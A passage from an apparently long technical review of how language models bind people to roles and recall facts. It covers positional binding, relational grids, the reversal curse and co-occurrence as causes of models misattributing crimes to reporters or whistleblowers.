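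Position is an unreliable cue in the middle of a list because the model's records of neighbouring positions overlap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a probe to identify a clause's place in the list from the model's vectors. It easily separated the first and last clauses but confused those in the middle, and the confusion grew as the list got longer. Feng and Steinhardt found much the same with tags that were too close together. It's less clear why models encode the middle so poorly, though it probably helps the first and last clauses that they have a neighbour on only one side.

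Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that gives each clause *i* a score:

score(*i*) = *w*(position) × *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*(word), if *i* is the clause with the matching word, + *w*(pointer), if *i* is the clause the pointer leads to

*N* is a bell curve centred on the clause number *p*, and *σ* is its width, which is larger for clauses in the middle. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 when compared with the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44 on average, which is worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). These scores come from the experiments that made the three methods disagree. When position agreed with the pointer or the matching word, the model consistently gave the right answer.

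### Errors this predicts in a story with many people

The formula predicts which errors a model will make when several people have different roles. Suppose an article introduces seven people in turn, and someone asks who the informant was. The weights below are invented for illustration, with *w*(position) = 10. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

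| Informant's place in the article | Width *σ* | Help from a word or pointer | Informant | Next to the informant | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | None | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fourth | 2 | None | 24.9% | 39.4% | 35.7% |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 points | 94.8% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

A model can identify the informant by position alone if the informant is introduced first. When the informant is introduced fourth and position is the only cue, the model is more likely to name the person introduced just before or just after instead. A matching word or a pointer corrects most of these errors.

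When a model gives the wrong name, it should therefore usually be the name of someone mentioned near the right person. In a report on a trial, the people mentioned near the defendant are often the accuser, a lawyer or a witness, so such an error would give one of them the culprit's role without inventing anyone. Errors should be most common for people mentioned in the middle of the article, where minor participants also tend to appear.

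Matching words will probably help less in real articles than in these tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used each name only once per text, but an article may mention Lee in ten sentences, and the word "Lee" matches all of them. A question may also use a different word from the article, such as "whistleblower" where the article has "the finance chief who reported the payments". The model would then have to rely more on position, which fails in the middle.

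Errors may also depend on how the user asks. In a clause like "Ravi testified against Lee", the answer to "Who testified against Lee?" is the first word, so retrieving it would depend on a pointer. The answer to "Whom did Ravi testify against?" is the last word, and retrieving it would depend on the word "Ravi". A model could get one question right and the other wrong even though both answers are in the same sentence.

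All of this should get worse in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause, and matching words also had less effect. The filler contained no people or things to keep track of. Real articles mention many of both, so they could be harder.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on articles about real people. They also apply only to recall from context. ChatGPT had no article in its context when it called Brian Hood a convict, so a blurred position can't explain that error. A blurred position could have contributed to the errors about Martin Bernklau and James Keene, which came from systems that used search, but there is no evidence that it did.

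### Several facts about each person

A model needs more than a single tag for each person when the text gives several facts about that person. Lee might have a lawyer, an employer and an accuser, and a model asked about one shouldn't name another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts like this, such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They found that models arrange such facts in something like a grid, with one number for the person and another for the relation.

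| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

A regression fitted to the vectors at the place names in the fifteenth layer of Llama 3 8B recovered both numbers almost perfectly using only two to five directions. One main direction separated the people and another separated the relations.

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it analogy questions such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to get the relation from Sean's example and the person from "Jose". When they increased the relation number by one, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. Changing the person number had the corresponding effect. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while the same disturbance along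 random directions had little effect.

The relation numbers don't depend only on order. In texts about jobs, the numbers for "works as" and "serves as" were close together, and far from those for "hates being" and "dislikes being". A model might therefore confuse two similar relations, such as "sued" and "accused", more easily than two different ones, although the study didn't test this.

The grid could in principle keep the direction of an act. "Dana accused Lee" would put Lee in the cell for Dana and "accused", and "Lee accused Dana" would put Dana in the cell for Lee and "accused". But a person in a story is often both a row and an entry. In "Dana accused Lee. Lee had hired Ravi", Lee is an entry in Dana's row and then needs a row of his own. Dai and colleagues list this as an open problem. They don't explain how a model assigns numbers when an attribute later becomes an entity, or how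 it chooses which entities get numbers. Their texts were also synthetic, and in a dataset of real documents they could find the grid only in passages that resembled their training examples.

Roles can also change during a story, as when prosecutors drop a charge. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied a simpler case, in which a text puts objects in boxes and then removes some of them. The models recorded a removal with a tag on the object, not on the combination of object and box, so the removal applied to the object everywhere. Erasing the tag at the object changed the answers, but erasing it at the box's name did not. If models handle legal cases the same way, which the experiments did not test, a model that reads that prosecutors dropped one of two charges against Lee might treat both as dropped.

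### How binding develops in training

Models learn binding tags during training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to find out when the tags appear. Each training example followed the pattern "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall", but used arbitrary tokens in new pairings so that the models could not memorize the answers.

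Li and Webb measured the flip rate, or how often swapping the tags makes the model give the other person's attribute. The flip rate was 100 percent when any token could serve as a name or an attribute during training, but only 44 percent when each token always served as one or the other. It was 23 percent when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A simpler network without attention heads also reached 100 percent, so varied training data seems to matter more than the transformer design.

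Ordinary tests may not reveal the difference. In another task, Li and Webb trained models to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. When each token always had the same place in the pattern during training, the models still scored close to 100 percent on ordinary test examples, but their flip rate fell from 98 percent to almost zero. The models seemed to have learned which tokens usually go where rather than the pattern. When Li and Webb then swapped the tokens' places in a test, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

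This suggests a risk for names that appear in only one role in training, such as the name of a notorious murderer. A model might rely on the usual role even when the text it is reading gives a different one. But the evidence is indirect. The fixed roles in the binding task were "name" and "attribute", not "accuser" and "accused", and large models learn from far more varied text than these small ones did.

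### Does the mechanism survive a change of wording?

Researchers often look for a circuit, which is a small set of a model's components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. If a model has one general method for binding, a circuit found on one wording should also work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by finding a circuit with one version of a task and running it on another. They kept 5 percent of the model's connections and scored the circuit by its faithfulness:

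faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(none))

Here *m* measures how strongly the model favors the right answer over a wrong one, and "none" means a model with all connections disrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and a score above 1 means it favors the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

One comparison covered 101 pairs of versions of tasks in which a model must bind objects to boxes. Both circuits worked on each other's version in only 28 pairs. In 70 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in three neither did. The answer's place in the list made a large difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93 on those same questions. This fits the finding by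 Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models use different methods for different places in a list.

The change from active to passive mattered less. Rai and colleagues tested it with sentences about Mary and John, who visit a store together. The active version breaks off at "John gave a drink to", and the model should add "Mary". The passive version breaks off at "John was given a drink by".

| Model | Active circuit on passive sentences | Passive circuit on passive sentences | Passive circuit on active sentences | Active circuit on active sentences |
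|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Only GPT-2 Small shows a large loss, and only in one direction. The test can't show that the circuits in the larger models handle roles in both voices, because the right answer is "Mary" in both versions. Mary receives the drink in the active sentence and gives it in the passive one, but a circuit that picks the name that hasn't been repeated would get both right without representing who gave the drink to whom. Replacing the names with labels such as "Person X" caused a larger loss than the passive did, and neither circuit worked fully on the other version in any of the three models.

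A circuit that works well may combine several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit found for each task alone was nearly useless on the other. A study that reports "the binding circuit" may likewise have found several mechanisms.

### Two people in one act

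None of the ten tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* has two people in opposite roles in the same act. The tasks include John filling a cup with beer, Mary playing pop music on the guitar and a toy in a box. They therefore leave out the step at which a role reversal would occur. To answer "Who loves tea?", a model has to find the right clause and name the only person in it. To answer "Who made the accusation?" after "Dana accused Lee", it has to choose between two people in the same clause. It can't do that using only the clause number and the fact that the answer must be a person.

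It isn't obvious how binding identifiers would apply to "Dana accused Lee." In "Dana is the accuser. Lee is the accused," each role has its own word, which can carry a tag, but "Dana accused Lee" has one verb for both roles. The model might tag Dana as agent and Lee as patient, or it might store both names together with the verb, as the grid would suggest. These possibilities predict different errors. Two similar role tags would produce a full swap, while a mistake in the grid's row would bring in someone from another clause.

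The sentences about doctors and nurses that Dawlah and colleagues used do describe one act involving two people, and a probe could read the roles from the whole residual stream. Of their interventions, only deleting the workspace specifically damaged answers about roles, and only in the larger Gemma model, so it is still unclear what models use to assign those roles. The tag-swapping experiment would test this more directly. Researchers could estimate the difference between agents and patients from many sentences in which the same people appear in both roles, swap it between "Dana" and "Lee", and ask who made the accusation. In a left-to-right model, they would also have to change the tokens after "Dana".

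## How does a model recall an event from training, and how can its direction be lost?

When a language model recalls a fact from training, it seems to gather stored associations with a name, combine them with what the question asks for, and give the answer with the highest total score. Some of these contributions add up, so a person with close links to an event could outscore the person who had the role being asked about. Models can also have trouble recalling a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it, a problem called the reversal curse. The curse can explain why a model that learned that Dana accused Lee fails to name Dana when asked who accused Lee, but nobody seems to have shown that it makes a model claim that Lee accused Dana.

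### From a name to an answer

Suppose a model read about Dana's accusation during training, and a user now types "Dana made an accusation against". The model has to get "Lee" from its weights. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise the usual account of how this works. It goes back mainly to Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and Geva and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), and it has three stages:

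1. The model gathers information about Dana in the vector at the last token of the name.
2. Attention heads pass the relation (making an accusation) to the last token of the prompt, "against".
3. Attention heads extract a fitting answer from what the feed-forward layers added at earlier tokens, and bring it to the last token.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, by Hernandez and colleagues, reported that for some relations a linear transformation approximates the step from the name to the answer well.

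*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains the gathering stage with an idealised example. At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", the model combines the two words into a feature for that person. The feature's outgoing weights encode facts about him, so the model adds those facts to the residual stream whenever the feature is active. In the same way, the vector at "Dana" might contain "fraud", "Lee" and "Kim" before the model has processed the rest of the prompt.

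Newer experiments mostly support the order of the stages. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), researchers blocked the last token from attending to the name or the relation, a few layers at a time. Performance fell sharply when they blocked attention in layers 10 to 20, with both English and non-English prompts. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that at the last token, the relation starts to control the output in the middle layers and the entity only in late layers. This held for four model architectures and eight kinds of prompt, but the prompts were about topics such as countries and plurals, not people in a scandal.

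The three stages are only a rough order of events. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a name's vector has to pass through for the model to recall a given fact. These sets often skipped layers and differed from fact to fact, so an engineer can't expect to find a fact about Dana in one fixed place.

A model may also have several facts to choose from. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on the year, and found two routes by which the year affects the answer in four open models. In one, the year changes the vector at the name, and attention heads then read the answer from that vector. In the other, the last token gets the year directly, and the feed-forward layers there favour the answer that fits it. The models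 used both routes for most questions, and the effects added up. Questions about roles pose a similar problem, since one event involves several names and the model has to select the one with the right role. However, the experiments covered only years.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers and found that a model's later layers also lower the scores of the name in the question and of answers the model has already given. If the same happens with "Who accused Lee?", the model would be unlikely to answer "Lee", but it could still answer "Dana", "Kim" or "Ravi".

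### When separate contributions add up

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so researchers can split the score of a possible answer (its logit) into parts from different sources. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described recall as several mechanisms whose outputs add together. Some depend mainly on the name in the question and others mainly on the relation.

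A sum of this kind can favour the wrong participant. Suppose Lee defrauded Kim, Dana reported it and Ravi covered the trial, and someone asks "Who defrauded Kim?" The scores below are invented. The model turns the totals into probabilities with the formula from the earlier example about the informant.

| Possible answer | Score from "Kim" | Score from "defrauded" | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
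| Lee | 3 | 3 | 6 | 31% |
| Dana | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 51% |
| Ravi | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7% |
| A famous swindler | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11% |

The famous swindler scores lower than Dana because he has no connection with Kim. Dana scores highest because of a strong connection with Kim and some connection with fraud, although the fraud connection comes from having reported one. To answer correctly, the model needs another contribution to the scores that depends on "Kim" and "defrauded" together. If that adds 2 points to Lee's total, Lee's probability rises to 77 percent and Dana's falls to 17 percent.

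Better scores for the separate words would fix this one question, but they can't work in general. Suppose that in another affair the roles were the other way round, so that Dana defrauded Pat and Lee reported it. Let *k* and *p* be Lee's lead over Dana in the scores from "Kim" and "Pat", and let *d* and *r* be Lee's lead in the scores from "defrauded" and "reported". A lead is negative if Dana is ahead. To answer all four questions correctly, the model needs:

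- Who defrauded Kim? *k* + *d* > 0
- Who reported the fraud against Kim? *k* + *r* < 0
- Who defrauded Pat? *p* + *d* < 0
- Who reported the fraud against Pat? *p* + *r* > 0

Adding the two conditions that end in "> 0" gives *k* + *d* + *p* + *r* > 0. Adding the other two gives *k* + *d* + *p* + *r* < 0. The sum can't be both positive and negative, so a model that only adds separate scores must get at least one question wrong.

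In real models, the name and the relation can also interact. In the experiments on years, the relation changed which attention heads read from the name's vector. The sum describes what happens when this interaction is weak, and nobody seems to have measured how strong it is for facts about who did what to whom.

Popovič and Färber's own experiments suggest where it may be weak. They had four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fill in two missing names in a sentence. Just before the model wrote the second name, a linear probe had to identify the relation between the two people or things from what each attention head was adding. With five possible relations, the probe was right about 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 65 percent when it was limited to what the heads had copied from the first name, so much of the information about the relation came from other words.

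The probe was also less precise for relations whose members tend to have many other connections, as people in a scandal often do. For example, Dana might be Lee's employee, Lee's accuser and a witness at the trial. Popovič and Färber point out that this pattern is only a correlation, and that a model may still choose the right answer where a linear probe fails.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model about each fact in both orders.

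| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the model was given a description that had always followed the name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Training it on other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did training it on a larger set of facts. Models from the same family don't have this problem when the fact is in the prompt, so the reversal curse affects recall from training, not from context.

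These errors seem to come partly from how models learn. When a left-to-right model trains on "Dana accused Lee", it learns to predict "Lee" from "Dana accused" but never has to predict "Dana" from "Lee". According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the model keys the fact on the subject and the words before it, and forms no such key for the object. Diffusion language models, by contrast, can read in both directions. In the one studied in that paper, the first layer merges the wording of the relation into the vector at the name, even when that wording comes after the name.

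Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap.

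### The curse in leading models

The gap is smaller in more recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model could produce each fact when given the original text leading up to it, then asked about the fact in the order of the article (a direct question) and in the opposite order (a reverse question). Among the facts that GPT-5 could produce from the original text, it correctly answered 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reverse ones. When it was allowed to think, or generate intermediate text before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

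Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so these results don't show whether later models still have the problem. They also aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 33 percent, because the facts and scoring were different.

In multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions and that the curse is a failure to retrieve it. This is weak evidence that models store roles, though, because the wrong options weren't necessarily other participants in the same event. If they weren't, a model could pick Dana without storing who accused whom.

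Several groups have reduced the reversal curse by changing how they train models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a gain of about 70 percentage points on one task after training a Llama model to use context from both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's score from almost zero to 50 percent by changing only the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact.

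That last method turns "Dana accused Lee" into "Lee accused Dana", which is normal English but false. Most longer sentences become obvious nonsense when reversed, so a model can probably learn to treat reversed text as a separate language. Short accusations may be an exception, and it would be worth testing whether reverse training causes role reversals in them.

Even a successful fix may not give the model a single record of the event. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training in which the model has to fill in hidden words. On the facts about invented celebrities, a BERT model answered 86.4 percent of reverse questions correctly and a Gemma model 45.0 percent. Both scored zero if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for.

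Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The two vectors were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't distinguish the difference between them from the difference between the fact's vector and that of some other fact. The researchers infer that the models had stored two separate entries, although they couldn't rule out a more complicated connection. If so, the entries could be inconsistent, and a model might correctly complete "Dana accused" but give the wrong name after "Lee was accused by".

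### Concepts succeed where names fail

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that a transformer can learn that facts are reversible if it doesn't have to deal with names. They gave every person and every relation its own input vector, so the model received "Tom Smith" as one concept instead of two words. A fact such as "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" became (*e*₁, *r*, *e*₂), and its reverse became (*e*₂, *r*⁻¹, *e*₁), where *r*⁻¹ is the relation "husband".

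The researchers used six pairs of relations and two separate groups of people. For one group, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so that the model could learn which relation reverses which. For the other, it contained only one direction of each fact, chosen at random, and they tested the model on the missing direction. They scored its answers by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right person is the model's top answer, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

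Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, and mostly did better when the training data included more people. These scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun used the saved version of each model that did best on the test facts. Still, the design of a transformer doesn't seem to prevent it from learning reversal.

They then gave each person a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten people sharing each token. Models of every depth got 0.0 percent of the reversed facts right. Wang and Sun propose two causes.

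The first is inconsistency. The model forms one representation of Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads his name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write his name. If training doesn't connect the two, what the model learns about Tom Smith as the subject of a sentence doesn't help it produce his name as an answer.

The other is entanglement, where learning about one person also changes the model's representation of another. In the setting with concepts, each person had a separate vector that training could adjust directly. With names, the model computes each person's vector from the tokens, so training can only change the weights that produce it, which are also used for other people's names.

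### How one person's update reaches another

Wang and Sun show this with the last feed-forward layer before the model has formed its representation of a person. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the activations of the layer's neurons for their names. Each neuron *i* has an output vector *v*ᵢ, and

*a* = Σ αᵢ*v*ᵢ and *b* = Σ βᵢ*v*ᵢ

Let *g*ₐ be the direction in which *a* should move to reduce the model's error, and *g*_b the same for *b*. If η is the learning rate, one step of training on both people changes their vectors by

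Δ*a* = η(‖α‖²*g*ₐ + (α·β)*g*_b)

Δ*b* = η(‖β‖²*g*_b + (α·β)*g*ₐ)

The formula leaves out the residual connection and assumes the activations stay the same during the step. The term α·β measures how much the activations for the two names overlap. If it isn't zero, each person's vector also moves in the direction meant for the other.

Take α = (1, 1, 0) for Lee and β = (0, 1, 1) for Dana, so that the two names share the middle neuron. Then *a* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ and *b* = *v*₂ + *v*₃. Training moves *v*₁ by η*g*ₐ, *v*₃ by η*g*_b and the shared *v*₂ by η(*g*ₐ + *g*_b). Adding these up gives

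Δ*a* = η(2*g*ₐ + *g*_b)

Δ*b* = η(*g*ₐ + 2*g*_b)

Lee's representation therefore takes in half as much of Dana's update as of its own. Suppose the training text describes Lee as a culprit, which should move Lee's vector by (1, 0), and Dana as a whistleblower, which should move Dana's by (0, 1). With η = 0.1, Lee's vector moves by (0.2, 0.1) and Dana's by (0.1, 0.2). Without a shared neuron, the vectors would move by (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2).

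In this example the roles mix but don't reverse, because each vector still moves more towards its own role than towards the other. If Dana's update were three times as large, perhaps because the batch contained more text about Dana, Lee's vector would move by (0.2, 0.3), mostly towards "whistleblower". Later training on Lee would push it back, so the formula shows how a single step could mix up the roles, but not that they would stay mixed up.

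The overlap depends largely on the names, so entanglement explains entity conflation (confusing two people with similar names) better than it explains reversing the roles in one event. Participants in an event often have quite different names, unless they belong to the same family. Wang and Sun mention that activations may overlap for other reasons too, but they varied only the names.

### An architecture that learns reversal

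To test their explanation, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts concepts instead of words. It is a version of the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a design the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A "recognition module" turns each name into a vector. A "semantic module" takes the vectors for Tom Smith and "wife" and predicts a vector for the answer. Training moves the prediction towards the recognition module's vector for Mary Stone and away from its vectors for other people in the same batch. Mary Stone has the same vector whether she appears in the input or is the answer to be predicted.

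This model did learn to reverse facts, which supports the idea that inconsistency was a cause. Its performance fell as more people shared each name, and in deeper versions it dropped almost to zero with 20 people per name. Deeper models also did worse in general, as expected if the mixing builds up from layer to layer.

Making the layers wider, from 768 to 1,280 dimensions, helped only a little. Replacing the recognition module with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has very many units but activates only a few for any input, so two names rarely share one. It had almost the same number of effective parameters as the wider module (61.4 million versus 61.1 million), so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. But adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer didn't help. Removing the entanglement seems to help only once the model has a consistent representation of each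 person.

The design isn't ready for real text. Wang and Sun had to specify where the concepts were, and the memory layer relies on each name referring to a different person or thing. They say that having two names for one thing would hinder learning, and two people sharing a name would presumably cause trouble too. They also used only relations that connect each person to exactly one other, as marriage usually does, which rules out "accused" because one person may accuse several others.

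### Tests of converse and inverse relations

Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models keep track of a relation's direction when they don't have to recall anything. In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, they used 1,240 facts covering 17 relations. They told the model to read a relation backwards, so that "(x, has part, y)" meant that y has a part called x, then asked it to choose the correct reading of a new example from two options.

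GPT-4 scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger priors from training, which override the instruction. The task is artificial and the models are old, but the result is an example of a model giving the opposite direction to the one in its prompt, which the reversal curse alone doesn't produce.

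*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, August 2026) tested five small open models on 5,457 real sentences from two datasets. For a sentence about the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage, for example, the models were asked for the relation from one person to the other and then in the opposite direction. The options were "child", "father" and an irrelevant answer. On the first dataset, the models' average scores, out of 100, were 35.0 in one direction and 54.1 in the other. On the second, they were 56.4 and 54.6, which is no clear difference.

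The wording of the questions makes these scores hard to interpret. For "What is the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr?", the researchers count "child" as correct because Aage is Niels's child. But some versions of the question explain that "child" means "subject has object as" a child. Under that definition, if Aage is the subject, the right answer would be "father". On the first dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6 in one direction when the question included these explanations and 2.7 without them. Guessing would score much higher than 2.7, so the model may have consistently read the question backwards or given its answers in the wrong form. Low scores on this test therefore don't prove that a model has confused father and son.

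Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, looked for direction in the models' vectors for single words. Robins are a kind of bird, for example, but birds aren't a kind of robin. Their probe computes a score for each relation from the two words' vectors:

score = *e*(robin)ᵀ *W* *e*(bird)

Here *W* is a matrix that the probe learns for that relation. Swapping the words has the same effect as flipping *W* across its diagonal, so the probe can represent direction only if *W* is not symmetric. The probe counted as correct on direction only if it identified the relation correctly in both orders, and the researchers subtracted the score it reached with random vectors. The best score was 0.18 out of 1, for a Llama model on "kind of" relations. For parts and wholes, no model scored above 0.07.

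Direction is evidently hard to read from these vectors, at least for words the probe wasn't trained on. But the probe often failed to identify the relation at all, so the scores don't show how often it found the right relation but got its direction wrong. Cao and colleagues also left out names and took the two words from different sentences. A model could keep track of who accused whom in an event even if the direction of the relation between "robin" and "bird" is hard to read from its vectors.

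### Failing to recall a name and asserting the reverse

"Dana accused Lee" has a valid inverse, "Lee was accused by Dana." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) distinguishes this inverse from an "over-reversal", which swaps only the two names. This gives "Lee accused Dana", which doesn't follow from the original fact. A model with the reversal curse fails to produce the valid inverse, while a model that makes a full role reversal error produces the over-reversal.

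The reversal curse might even make a model less likely to swap the roles. To complete "Lee accused" with "Dana", a model needs a connection from Lee to Dana. Training on "Dana accused Lee" provides a connection only from Dana to Lee, and when Berglund and colleagues tested models in the reverse order, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. If a model does say that Lee accused Dana, it has probably learned to connect Lee with Dana from other text.

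Still, a model that can't recall a name often gives a wrong one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports that GPT-4 invented an answer when it failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, fewer than 5 percent of responses were partly correct, unverifiable or refusals, so most failures must have been wrong answers. The prompts asked for only the answer, which may have encouraged guessing. The researchers didn't record whether the wrong names belonged to other participants in the same event.

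The reversal curse could lead to a role reversal error in two steps. The model would first fail to recall the right person or role, and then answer with something else it associates with the event. For example, if most articles introduced Brian Hood as "the whistleblower, Brian Hood", a model would learn to recall his name from "whistleblower" but not "whistleblower" from his name. It might still connect his name with the bribery affair and the affair with guilty pleas, and so describe him as having pleaded guilty.

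There is good reason to doubt this hypothesis. Berglund and colleagues note that articles often give a fact in both orders. Many articles about Hood probably put his name first, though nobody outside OpenAI can check what ChatGPT's training data contained about him. The additive account also explains the error without the reversal curse, since Hood's name and the question could each have contributed to the wrong answer.

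An experiment with invented events could separate these explanations. Researchers would write 300 affairs, each with an accuser, an accused and a reporter, and assign 900 invented names to the roles at random. Every affair would come with neutral sentences that mention all three people in varying order without giving their roles. The affairs would then fall into three groups:

| Group | What the training text says about the accusation |
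|---|---|
| One order | "Dana accused Lee" |
| Both orders | "Dana accused Lee" and "Lee was accused by Dana", with the same total number of sentences |
| No roles | Only the neutral sentences |

After training, the researchers would ask "Who accused Lee?" and count how often the model names the reporter, Ravi. If the model chose at random among the wrong names, it would name Ravi about once in 900 answers. A much higher rate would show that the model replaces the missing name with someone from the same affair. The group without roles would show how often association alone produces such answers.

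To test for over-reversal, researchers would give the model the words "Lee accused" and compare the probability of "Dana" with that of an accuser from another event. If "Dana" is more probable in the group with one order than in the group without roles, then learning that Dana accused Lee has itself made the model more likely to say that Lee accused Dana.

Comparing training on one order with training on both tests whether the reversal curse contributes to role errors. It does if the model names Ravi more often when it has seen only one order. If the rates are equal, the errors have another cause, and training on both orders would not prevent them.

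## Why does a person's name attract someone else's role?

A model might give a reporter or a whistleblower the criminal's role for at least three reasons. The name may have appeared near crimes so often in training that the model associates the two, whatever the person did. The model may recognise the name and answer even though it has learned too little about the person to answer correctly. Or it may associate certain kinds of people with certain kinds of acts, and name whoever fits. Researchers have found each effect in controlled tests, but mostly in tests about jobs, awards and places rather than people's roles in crimes.

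### A reporter in 400 crime stories

Suppose a model's training text contains a million articles, of which 2 percent are crime stories. Ravi, the court reporter, appears in 500 articles. He wrote 400 of them about crimes, and none accuses him of anything. Lee, who defrauded Kim, appears in 40 articles, all about the fraud. A common measure of association, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often a name and a topic appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

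PMI(name, crime) = log₂ [ P(crime | name) / P(crime) ]

For Ravi this gives log₂(0.80 / 0.02) = 5.3, and for Lee log₂(1.00 / 0.02) = 5.6.

| Person | Articles | Crime stories | PMI with crime | Crime stories that accuse the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi, reporter | 500 | 400 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Lee, culprit | 40 | 40 | 5.6 | 40 |
| Ana, librarian | 500 | 10 | 0.0 | 0 |

Ravi's PMI with crime is almost as high as Lee's, and his raw count of crime stories is ten times Lee's. Both measures count a byline the same as a conviction, and more articles by Ravi would only raise his count. Only the last column distinguishes Ravi from Lee, and a pure association score doesn't use it.

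*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) found that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text containing new facts tended to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them. This co-occurrence knowledge was in the middle layers, and it was enough for simple questions but not for most reasoning. Knowledge of the facts themselves was in the lower layers. Models learned a fact better from texts that only implied it than from texts that stated it outright, which is a little worrying for crime reporting, since most of it states things outright.

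Guessing from associations is sometimes reasonable. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a person with an Italian name. If the training text doesn't mention where that person was born, Rome is a better guess than a random city. But the same kind of guess about Ravi would be defamatory, and the training text contains the right answer in his case.

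### When a common fact hides a rarer one

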